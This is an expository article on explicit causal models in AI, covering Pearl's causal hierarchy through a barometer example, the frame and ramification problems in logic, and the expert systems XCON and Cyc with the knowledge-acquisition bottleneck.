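# Explicit causal models in AI: why they are hard to scale and where they still work

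## What an explicit causal model contains and what grows with its size

An explicit causal model describes what causes what in some part of the world, in a form that people can read and computers can calculate with. It names a set of variables, states which ones directly affect which others, and gives a rule for each effect. The idea comes more from statistics than from computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces it to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and economists, epidemiologists and philosophers have added to it since.

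In the 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers began trying to give machines written knowledge of causes across large areas of life. Over the following decades they tried logic, hand-written rules, networks of probabilities, and programs that extract causal claims from data or text. Models of a few dozen variables often work well, but attempts to cover a broad area of knowledge have mostly disappointed. A very small model makes the reasons easier to follow.

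### Three variables and two arrows

Falling air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather. A model of this needs three *variables*, which are things that can take different values: whether the pressure is low, whether the barometer reads low, and whether a storm comes. Each is true or false on a given day.

The *causal graph* shows the variables as points, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

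barometer reads low ← low pressure → storm

Each variable also needs a *mechanism*, which is the rule, equation or probability table that determines its value from its direct causes. In this example the mechanisms are small tables with illustrative numbers.

| Variable | Direct cause | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | none in the model | true with probability 0.3 |
| Barometer reads low | low pressure | 0.95 if pressure is low, 0.05 if not |
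| Storm | low pressure | 0.8 if pressure is low, 0.1 if not |

Suppose someone looks at the barometer and sees a low reading. How likely is a storm? Low readings come from two sources, low-pressure days and instrument errors on other days:

P(barometer low) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32

Low pressure accounts for 0.285 of that 0.32, so after a low reading the chance that pressure really is low is 0.285 / 0.32, or about 0.89. The storm forecast follows:

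P(storm | barometer low) ≈ 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72

Now suppose that someone opens the case and pushes the needle down by hand. This is an *intervention*: it sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes are doing. The notation for it is do(barometer low). To work out its effect, one throws away the barometer's table, puts the fixed value in its place, and erases the arrow running from pressure to barometer. The other two tables stay as they were. The needle now carries no information about the pressure, which is low with the same probability as on any other day:

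P(storm | do(barometer low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

So observing a low reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.72, while forcing the instrument to read low leaves the probability at 0.31.

An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial must choose the setting independently of the air pressure, for example by flipping a coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, if the experimenter checks the pressure first and sets the dial to match, the dial will still correlate with storms.

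The same arithmetic works for any causal graph without cycles. The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. In this example, that is P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). An intervention removes the factor for the variable it sets and leaves the others unchanged (Gutmann 2025, University of Edinburgh course slides).

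### What would have happened otherwise

A *counterfactual* is a question about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose the pressure was low yesterday and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the pressure had been normal?

Yesterday's storm suggests that wind, moisture and other things missing from the model were favourable, and they would have been just as favourable under normal pressure. The storm rate on normal days, 0.1, is therefore not the right answer, because it leaves out this evidence. The standard procedure is to use the evidence to update beliefs about the background conditions, then carry out the intervention on the model, and then calculate the consequence under the updated beliefs. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) sets out these steps before adapting them to quantum physics.

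For this the storm's probability table is not enough. One needs an equation that fixes the storm from the pressure and the background conditions together. Let the background be a single number U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and say that on low-pressure days a storm comes whenever U is below 0.8. For normal days, here are two possible rules:

- A storm comes when U is below 0.1. Yesterday's storm shows that U was below 0.8, so the chance that it was also below 0.1 is 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125.
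- A storm comes when U is above 0.9. Yesterday's U was below 0.8, so the chance is zero.

Both rules give storms on exactly 10% of normal days. No amount of weather records could distinguish them, and neither could an experiment that controlled the pressure. From the tables alone, one can conclude only that the answer lies between 0 and 0.125.

That range is narrow enough to be useful, but others are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer, in a population where the cancer rate is 11% among exposed people and 6% among the rest. The probability that Ted would not have developed cancer without the exposure is somewhere between 0.45 and 1. American civil courts ask whether such a claim is more probable than not, and this range can't settle that because it includes values both below and above 0.5.

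### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). In his Turing Award lecture, Pearl (2021) reduces them to "What is?", "What if?" and "Why?". *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adopts another way to distinguish the upper two levels: questions about interventions are typically about the future, while counterfactual questions are about something that has already happened.

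*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes how each level requires more of the model. Association requires only a joint probability distribution over the variables. Intervention requires a graph whose arrows represent causation, and counterfactuals require the underlying equations, as with the two storm rules.

The levels can give very different answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of a drug that doctors tend to prescribe to patients with high blood pressure. In this imaginary population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and they usually survive anyway. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug lowers survival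 overall, although the observed figures make it look beneficial. At the counterfactual level, about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, except in a vanishingly small set of models, even complete knowledge at one level of the causal hierarchy leaves questions at the next level open. Answering them requires information from outside the data, usually a causal graph. They also call a full set of equations "essentially hopeless" to obtain in many practical settings, with exceptions in some sciences, such as molecular biology and Newtonian physics.

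### Correlations, rules and triples

People often mistake simpler things for causal models, most commonly correlations, which have no direction. In his 1996 lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) observed that the language of probability can express only that mud and rain go together, not that "mud does not cause rain".

The joint probabilities in the barometer example don't determine what happens when someone moves the needle. Suppose the needle controlled the air pressure and the pressure controlled the storms, so that the graph was the chain barometer → pressure → storm. With suitable tables, this chain gives every combination of the three variables the same probability as the real graph does, so an observer who only watches could not tell the two apart. But in the chain, pushing the needle down gives a storm with probability 0.72, whereas in the real graph it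 has no effect on storms.

The direction of an if-then rule is not necessarily causal. "If the barometer is low, expect a storm" is a good rule that is right 72% of the time. "If someone pushes the needle down, the barometer is low" is also a good rule, but a program that chains the two together will forecast a storm whenever someone pushes the needle down. The first rule runs from evidence to a conclusion and the second from a cause to its effect, and the if-then form doesn't mark the difference. A programmer could add an exception for this case, but in a causal graph, erasing the arrow from air pressure to the barometer reading handles every case in which someone sets the needle by hand.

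A *causal triple* is a statement of the form (cause, relation, effect), such as (smoking, causes, cancer). Triples are easy to collect in large numbers, and a set of them looks a lot like a causal graph, but they lack the mechanism. The smoking triple leaves out how much smoking raises the risk, over how many years, and how it combines with other causes.

Triples also omit how causes combine, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. A gas grill needs both gas and an igniter to produce a flame. A window breaks if either Suzy or Billy throws a rock at it. As triples, the two situations look identical because each has two causes and one effect. But if one cause is missing, the grill has no flame, while the window still breaks. A causal graph doesn't record this difference either. The equations do, using multiplication for the grill and a maximum for the window.

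A missing arrow between two variables in a causal graph is a claim that neither directly affects the other. A set of triples lacks such claims, because a missing triple may only mean that nobody has written it down.

### What a graph saves

Large models are feasible only because of those denials. Twenty yes/no variables can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so a full table needs 1,048,575 probabilities, one fewer than the number of combinations because they must add up to 1. If no variable in the graph has more than three direct causes, each variable needs at most eight numbers, one for each combination of its causes, and the whole model needs at most 20 × 8 = 160. (The true maximum is 143, since in a graph without cycles the earliest variables can't have three causes each.) Adding a variable doubles the full table but adds at most eight numbers to the model with the graph.

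The saving depends on variables having few direct causes and few possible values. A variable with ten values, and three direct causes with ten values each, needs 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 numbers by itself. Real models show how much this matters. These are from bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a collection of networks that researchers use as benchmarks:

| Network | Variables | Arrows | Numbers needed |
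|---|---|---|---|
| CHILD | 20 | 25 | 230 |
| ALARM | 37 | 46 | 509 |
| MILDEW | 35 | 46 | 540,150 |
| MUNIN (full) | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 |

ALARM and MILDEW have almost the same number of variables and the same number of arrows, but MILDEW needs about a thousand times as many parameters, largely because some of its variables take dozens of values.

The repository classifies networks with more than 1,000 variables as "massive", and all four networks in that category are versions of MUNIN, a model for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. The category is this small even though many networks have been published. *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024) collects more than 200 from academic papers.

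Graphs handle growth in storage better than other kinds of growth. But the number of pairs of variables grows with the square of the number of variables. ALARM has 666 pairs and MUNIN has 541,320. The builders have to be right about whether an arrow connects each pair, and in MUNIN only 1,397 pairs have one. Nobody considers half a million pairs one at a time, but the finished graph still commits its builders to an answer on each.

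### The work of building one

For a large domain, somebody has to carry out each of the following steps.

1. Choose the variables, and decide how finely to divide them. If the model records pressure only as low or not low, a needle at the very bottom of the dial still carries extra information about the storm, and the simple graph is no longer quite right.
2. State which variables directly affect which. "Direct" is relative to the variables on the list. Put wind between pressure and storm, and an arrow that was correct yesterday may have to go.
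3. Supply a mechanism for every effect, from experts, experiments or data. There are shortcuts, such as the noisy-OR rule, which treats each cause as having its own independent chance of producing the effect.
4. Compute answers. A model that fits on one page can still take very long to query, depending on how tangled its graph is, which researchers measure by its treewidth.
5. Check the model against the world and keep it up to date. The barometer example shows one difficulty here, since a completely wrong graph can fit every observation.

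Building and using a causal model with three variables takes a few minutes. With a thousand variables, it can take a team of specialists years, and some projects have aimed for far more, such as Cyc, which tried to write down everyday knowledge by hand. As the domain grows, the steps can fail separately and for different reasons, and more labour, data or computing power may or may not fix them. For example, everyone may know a domain's mechanisms when its graph is too complex to compute with, or people may disagree about what the variables should be even though the graph is easy to compute with.

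## Stating in logic what an action changes and what it leaves alone

In a causal graph, the missing arrow from barometer to storm means that pushing the needle down does not affect the weather. The researchers who began formalising cause and effect for machines in the 1960s worked in mathematical logic, where omitting a statement does not make it false. They therefore had to state what each action leaves unchanged, which turned out to be much harder than stating what it changes.

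John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969 and named it the *frame problem*. They used the *situation calculus*, a notation that treats the world as a series of snapshots, or situations. An action leads from one situation to the next, and properties such as a box's colour can differ between situations.

### A red box in the garden

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan explains the problem with two statements:

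- After Paint(x, c), the object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), the object x is at position p.

Suppose a program is given only two statements, that a red box is in the house and that moving the box to the garden puts it in the garden. If someone then moves the box, the program can infer that it is in the garden but not that it is still red. People know that moving a box doesn't change its colour, but the two statements don't rule out a change.

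The direct remedy is to add *frame axioms*, which state what an action does not change. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Because most actions leave most properties alone, M actions and N properties need almost M × N frame axioms. A domain with 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs about 100,000, nearly all of them too obvious for a person to mention, and each new action adds about 1,000 more.

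McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem while trying to prove that someone who looks up a phone number and dials it will end up in a conversation. The proof failed until they added a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book.

### The Yale shooting problem

It would be much shorter to state once that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because in classical logic a new statement never removes an old conclusion. After somebody moves a red box, a program should conclude that the box is still red, but drop that conclusion if it learns that the box was moved into a vat of paint.

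Around 1980, researchers built *nonmonotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy proposed labeling the exceptions "abnormal". A fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. The program then considers only accounts of what happened that contain no unnecessary abnormality.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a story that became famous as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The axioms are that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them (and is abnormal with respect to their staying alive), and that facts otherwise persist. The person ought to die, but two accounts fit the axioms:

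| Account | Gun after the wait | Person after the shot | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unwanted | not loaded | alive | the wait unloads the gun |

Each account has one abnormality that cannot be removed. The logic does not favor either account, so we can conclude only that the person ends up alive or dead.

The unwanted account comes from making the default assumptions in reverse order, starting with the assumption that the person survives the shot. The gun then can't have been loaded when it was fired, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This reasoning would be right if someone had seen the person walk away, but here survival is only assumed, and the assumption is used as if it were evidence about what happened earlier.

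Hanks and McDermott found the same two accounts in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in a logic that McDermott had helped to design. Making the assumptions in order from earliest to latest gives the right answer, but they saw no way to express that preference in any of the three logics. Other researchers were already extending the logics to allow it. Hanks and McDermott objected that the ordering was now the real theory of the reasoning and the logic added nothing of substance. They also admitted that the ordering suits only stories that cover a short time. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, one should no longer expect the gun to be loaded.

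Reiter had published his own default in 1980: if a property held before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds, conclude that it does. Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the Yale example discredited the whole approach for years without ever testing this rule. Reiter's default works when the programmer also writes effects as one-way rules. "If the gun is loaded and someone fires it, the person dies" then lets a program infer the death from the loaded gun, but not an unloaded gun from survival. No rule can unload the gun, so it stays loaded and the person dies. An ordinary logical implication also allows the reverse inference, so writing the effect that way brings back the unwanted account in which the gun becomes unloaded and the person survives.

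### Reiter's successor state axioms

Reiter later found a solution that needs no defaults. For each property, the programmer collects every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and combines them in one *successor state axiom*:

property holds after action a ⇔ a makes it true, or (it held before and a does not make it false)

For the box, this becomes:

box is red after a ⇔ a paints it red, or (it was red before and a does not paint it another colour)

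A red box that somebody moves is still red, because moving it is not painting it. In the shooting story, the gun is loaded after an action if that action loaded it or if it was already loaded. The person is alive after an action if they were alive before it and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. Applying these rules to loading, waiting and shooting gives exactly one outcome, the person's death, which is the correct one.

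A domain with 1,000 properties needs 1,000 of these axioms instead of 100,000 frame axioms. Each of the 1,000 plays the same role as a mechanism in a causal model.

The saving comes from "if and only if", which assumes that the programmer has listed every way the property can change. The assumption can fail, and the title of Reiter's 1991 paper calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)". Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990) develops a closely related method for what its subtitle calls "Worlds with Fully Specified Actions", and begins with a room where the only possible agents are a man, a robot and a cat. If a child with a crayon enters the box's world, the axiom about the box's colour becomes false, but a program using it will still conclude with certainty that the box is red.

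Successor state axioms solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one, a distinction Thielscher (1999) makes in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*. To update a full description of the world, a program has to apply the axiom for each property after each action, even if the action didn't affect that property. With 1,000 properties, a plan of 50 actions takes 50,000 such steps, most of which only confirm that nothing changed. The basic situation calculus also lacks durations, simultaneous actions, continuous change and hidden outside events, as Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in *KR & R*.

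### The suitcase with two latches

Actions also have indirect effects, and working these out is called the *ramification problem*. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) imagines someone flipping a switch. A lamp goes out, somebody walks into a chair in the dark, and the chair falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

A programmer could write all of an action's indirect effects into the laws that describe it, but the number of laws can grow exponentially. Suppose one switch belongs to n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. Describing the effects of flipping the shared switch then takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of switch positions. Ten circuits need 2,048 laws, and a single new fact about the domain could mean rewriting them all.

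It is more economical to state general facts about the domain once and derive the indirect effects from them. The logician Fangzhen Lin's example of how this goes wrong is a suitcase with a spring and two latches, which opens when both latches are up. Suppose latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up, and the case is closed. Someone flips latch 1 up. A plain constraint, "if both latches are up, the case is open", fits two outcomes:

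- Latch 2 stays up and the case springs open.
- Latch 2 drops and the case stays closed.

Each outcome changes one thing besides the latch that the person flipped, so preferring minimal change doesn't help choose between them. The problem is that the constraint is logically equivalent to "if latch 1 is up and the case is closed, latch 2 is down". Someone who sees the case closed with latch 1 up can correctly infer that latch 2 is down, but those facts don't cause latch 2 to move.

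Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, concluded that constraints on what is true are too weak to specify an action's indirect effects. He added a predicate to the situation calculus, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes the proposition p to have the truth value v in situation s. In the suitcase example, the law is that both latches being up causes the case to be open. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, reached the same view, apparently independently, and the two papers appeared back to back in the same conference proceedings.

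McCain and Turner give a precise test for whether a situation can follow an action. The new situation must consist of exactly the action's direct effects, the facts that did not change, and what follows from these by the causal laws, applied only in their forward direction. If the case springs open, latch 1 is up because the person flipped it, latch 2 is up because it was already up, and the case is open by the causal law. If latch 2 drops instead, latch 1 is up because the person flipped it and the case is closed because it was closed before, but nothing accounts for latch 2 being down, so this outcome fails the test.

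The test also identifies impossible actions. Anyone who is walking is alive. If this is written as a plain constraint, making a dead man walk would bring him back to life. If it is written as a causal law that being dead causes not walking, the test finds no possible next situation, so nobody can perform the action. McCain and Turner summarise their theory as replacing the word "implied" with "caused" in the definition of an indirect effect.

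A one-way arrow is not enough when either of two things can change the other. Thielscher describes two switches joined by a spring that prevents both from being closed at once, so closing either one pushes the other open. If both are momentarily closed, the right correction depends on which one somebody has just moved, so the program has to track the latest changes as well as the current state. Successor state definitions that describe each switch in terms of the other are also inadequate, because they no longer rule out both switches changing together for no reason.

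After these repairs, the logic had causation as a primitive notion, but its users disagreed about what it meant. In an online debate about *Ramifications and sufficient causes* (Grünwald 1998), Peter Grünwald asked whether the suitcase is open because the latches *are* up or because somebody *put* them up. He preferred Pearl's do(), because one can usually tell whether an intervention took place, whereas people use the word "caused" for many things. Vladimir Lifschitz replied with an example from the philosopher John Searle: gravity explains why a table presses on a rug, and gravity is not an event. Grünwald accepted that interventions don't cover every kind of causation, but thought they covered most of the examples in the field. He also remarked that his predicate and Lin's were almost the same formally.

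### The conditions nobody listed

A rule about an action must also state the conditions under which the action works, and someone can always add another condition. McCarthy's example of this *qualification problem* is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and it must not leak.

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes had already listed ways in which their phone call could fail. The page might be missing from the phone book, the other person might have only just got a telephone, or the phone system might be out of order. They suggested stating that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, which again relies on defaults. A default that as few actions as possible will fail has its own version of the Yale problem. If someone pushes a potato into a car's exhaust pipe and then tries to start the engine, the engine should fail to start.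 But the default equally allows that the person couldn't push the potato in, for some unexplained reason, and the engine started. Causal information rules out the unwanted account here too, because the potato explains the engine's failure and nothing explains the failure to insert the potato.

Defaults cannot produce a complete list of conditions, however. A default lets a program act without checking for a potato in the tailpipe, but a program that is told about one can change its conclusion only if someone has written down how a potato there affects the engine.

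### Deciding what is relevant

The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus saw a wider problem behind the logical one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan illustrates it with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot must then revise its database of facts. The cup has moved, the teapot hasn't, and any spoon in the cup has moved too. The problem is how the robot can be sure that it has revised everything it should. A robot with few facts can check them one by one, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have to check all its facts every time it moved an arm.

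In practice, most programs follow what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy: they update the facts they know have changed and leave the rest. This is fast, but it can miss what happened to the spoon. The robot could instead consider only the relevant facts, but relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know about the patch of shelf that the cup was covering. Programmers can write rules about which facts matter in which context, but the robot then needs a way to recognise the context. Dreyfus argued that recognising a context requires a broader context, and so on without end.

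McDermott answered that people miss consequences too. Novice chess players overlook moves that follow from what they can see on the board, so a machine that stops reasoning early and is sometimes wrong is no worse off than people are. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain where to stop, which was the original question.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so switching the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe. A logician can write this effect in one short statement, as Shanahan notes, so the example does not undermine the technical solutions. It does show that inertia is a reasonable default only when the properties are sensibly chosen. Choosing the variables in a causal graph raises the same difficulty.

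Shanahan judges the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and there is good evidence for this. Logicians can run their theories on answer set solvers, which are programs that find every set of conclusions consistent with given rules and defaults. *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (Lee and Palla, 2014) translates two of the main logics of action into a form that these solvers accept. Lifschitz describes a program from 2001, the RCS Advisor, that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed. Its programmers wrote rules for the direct effect of flipping a switch and for how the rest of the system responds, and relied on Reiter's default for everything that stays the same.

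The space shuttle's control system had a fixed set of switches and wires, and engineers knew how they all fitted together, but nobody has a comparable list for a household. There, solutions to the frame problem still save a programmer from writing that painting a box doesn't move it, but the programmer has to write down every effect, including that sunlight fades paint and that children draw on boxes.

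### McDermott's critique and the replies

In the late 1970s, Hayes proposed a much larger use of logic: a "naive physics", or formal theory of what ordinary people know about objects, liquids, space and movement. He wanted researchers to write down this knowledge on a large scale before worrying about programs that would use it. The plan fitted a division that McCarthy had long defended. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) divides the field into an epistemological part, which concerns facts about the world, and a heuristic part, which concerns how to search and solve problems with those facts.

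McDermott, who had worked on this programme, turned against it in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He argued that writing down knowledge separately from its use makes sense only if most thinking is deduction, because then the axioms alone determine what follows. He thought that very little thinking is deductive. Someone who finds an empty soda cup forms a view of how it was emptied, but can't deduce it. The nonmonotonic logics were supposed to cover such cases, but the Yale example had shown that they could lead to conclusions their designers never intended. He saw no way to test a body of written knowledge without deduction as a guide, except by building a program that uses it.

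Jon Doyle, who had designed one of the nonmonotonic logics with McDermott, agreed with much of this. In his reply, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), he argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so each step should be judged by whether it is rational. He considered most valid deductions a waste of time and noted that two agents with the same beliefs can be "competent or comatose" depending on what they want. Doyle still thought that researchers should write things down before programming, including preferences and plans as well as facts, and that they should treat a default as a preference for making a certain assumption.

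McCarthy conceded less in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), a computer file he wrote before the critique was published. He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but said deduction is still essential. Within months, his group had produced two formalisms that handled the shooting problem. He accepted that McDermott might yet find a puzzle that took years to solve, and said the logicians would keep working.

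McCarthy also conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it, because no formalism was general enough. He thought Hayes's naive physics was on the wrong track because it described everything in terms of regions of space and time. In his view, everyday reasoning has to work without precise theories or measurements, and without a clear boundary between the thing in question and the rest of the world. If someone drops a barometer from a roof and times its fall, a physics formula gives the height of the building, but common sense has to choose that formula and judge that nothing else matters much. On this account, deciding what is relevant to a problem is part of the reasoning, whereas the successor state axioms and the RCS Advisor need a person to decide that beforehand.

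People kept writing axioms after the critique, and Cyc's builders did so by hand on a far larger scale. McCarthy ended his notes with the challenge that the only way to beat the logicians was to find something much better that wasn't "just logic in disguise". Language models, which answer everyday questions without any written axioms, are now a strong candidate. But McCarthy also bet that anyone who wanted common sense in a form people could communicate would end up reintroducing most of logic, and language models store what they learn in numerical weights that nobody can simply read.

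## Entering knowledge by hand: expert systems and Cyc

While logicians argued about frame axioms, other researchers were writing down what specialists know and putting it to commercial use. Their programs, called *expert systems*, apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to a list of facts in memory. A fact stays on the list until a rule removes it, so nobody has to write an axiom saying that moving a box doesn't change its colour. The hard part was getting the rules from specialists and keeping them correct.

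### How Digital Equipment's experts became rules

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large American computer maker, let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order might lack a necessary part or include parts that didn't work together. Technical editors caught these mistakes by hand and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. They had become a bottleneck, and Digital had tried and failed several times to automate the job with ordinary programs.

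In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the McDermott who criticised the logicians) began work on a program called R1, which Digital later renamed XCON. He recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he spent several days learning the task from a Digital engineer who had already divided it into subtasks, took home two configuration manuals, and wrote a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months. One rule is, roughly, that if the program is fitting modules into a cabinet, the next module connects terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable circuit board has enough free slots, then the program should check whether there is panel space for the module.

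The prototype could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. To find the rest, he ran it on more orders and showed the results to Digital's experts. When an expert spotted a mistake, McDermott and the expert discussed when the program's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. One mistake usually led to several new rules, because the expert would also mention related situations. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

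That autumn, six experts checked R1's work on the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned details finer than those the human configurers worked out. Developing R1 to this point had taken less than a person-year.

McDermott thought he had been lucky in his choice of computer. He and a colleague had nearly started with another Digital line, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He doubted that Digital would ever have taken up the program if they had started there. The structure of the task also helped, because the program never had to undo a step if it placed the parts in the right order.

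R1's rules are not a causal model. The rule about terminals gives the next step but not what would go wrong if someone skipped it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described a "middle road" of systems that hold experts' knowledge explicitly, but mostly as ready-made tactics rather than first principles. Systems that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that they were too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them. The tactics are fast, but each one combines several facts about the hardware without recording them separately. When one of those facts changes, someone has to work out which tactics depended on it.

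### Half the rules every year

| Date | Rules in R1/XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| about 1981 | about 1,000 |
| 1983 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, a 1983 talk by a member of Digital's AI staff, describes how Digital maintained R1 after Carnegie Mellon handed it over. Digital assigned the work to a group of its own engineers. Most of them were not AI specialists, and none knew the language McDermott had written the rules in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain the program alone. Digital then set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to support such systems. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

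By 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day, in a program whose first 750 rules had taken less than a year to write. XCON still worked well, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language and started rewriting the program in it. Wright (1993) considered the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

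Much of this work was unavoidable, because Digital kept bringing out new products and any program that configured them would have had to change. Writing the program as rules made the work harder, because R1's language considers every rule at every step and, when two rules apply, usually runs the more specific one. A programmer who adds a rule can therefore stop an old one from working without looking at the old one.

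XCON was still worth the trouble, since it saved Digital an estimated $40 million a year. Its success helped start a boom in expert systems that had faded by the early 1990s. Few companies had both such a narrow, valuable task and experts who could recognise a wrong answer on sight. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018, a speaker from Cycorp, which develops Cyc, described the company as the last large expert system company still in business.

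### The bottleneck and the measles

Researchers called the slow transfer of knowledge from people to programs the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Experts can usually do their work without being able to state the rules they follow, so an engineer has to draw the rules out one case at a time, as McDermott did. Hiring more engineers helps only if the experts have time to talk to them.

Expert systems were also *brittle*, meaning that they failed badly and without warning just outside the area their rules covered. Douglas Lenat, the computer scientist who founded Cyc, liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because the car had reddish spots. More medical rules would not have helped, because a doctor would never think of mentioning that cars don't catch measles.

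Lenat concluded that these programs lacked the knowledge that everybody has but nobody writes down. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to encode it by hand. He had discussed the idea with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the computer scientist Alan Kay, and estimated that it would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, according to a profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. The team first encoded encyclopedia articles, but soon decided that the useful part was what a reader must already know to understand them, and encoded that instead.

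Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of the project's axioms. People have to be awake to eat, and they can't remember the future. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in two gives two smaller lumps, but cutting a table in two doesn't give two tables. By then the team had spent a person-century on the project and had entered about a million such axioms by hand, using about 100,000 concepts.

Lenat warned against reading much into these counts. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one statement that different occupations are more or less separate made a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary.

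### Cyc's language and its contexts

The team began with *frames*, which are records with slots, such as a slot for a car's colour. Many ordinary statements were awkward to express in frames, for example that one city lies between two others, that one government believes another wants something, or that people violate one rule more often than another. The team therefore moved to CycL, a language based on predicate logic with several extensions. CycL treats events as objects. If John gives Mary a book, the giving gets its own name, and separate statements record who gave, who received and what changed hands. Somebody can later add the date or the place without redefining "give".

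No program can draw every valid conclusion from statements in a language this expressive, so Lenat gave up completeness and had his team write specialised reasoning programs, each fast on one kind of problem. Cyc had two of these programs in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The general-purpose reasoner was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and the team switched it off in 2010.

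Cyc's builders put each statement into one or more contexts, which they call *microtheories*. The statement "you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts" belongs to a context that assumes adequate light, people who can see, and no heart surgery in progress. The statement "you can't see anything" belongs to a context that assumes total darkness. Keeping the two in separate contexts prevents them from contradicting each other. A statement can move to another context only if it includes the assumptions that the two contexts don't share.

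This is a partial answer to the qualification problem. The context states conditions such as "there is enough light" and "the person is awake" once, so the builder doesn't have to attach them to every statement about seeing. But someone has to decide which context each statement belongs in. In 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts. By 2010 it had more than 20,000, some of them fifty levels deep in the hierarchy. A trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new statement.

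### Arguments instead of probabilities

Each statement in Cyc originally also had a number for how certain it was, much like the certainty factors in MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system. The team abandoned the numbers because nobody knew the real probabilities and people were making the numbers up. Someone who wanted one rule to take precedence over another would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place. Lenat wrote that the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people doing this to hundreds of thousands of rules.

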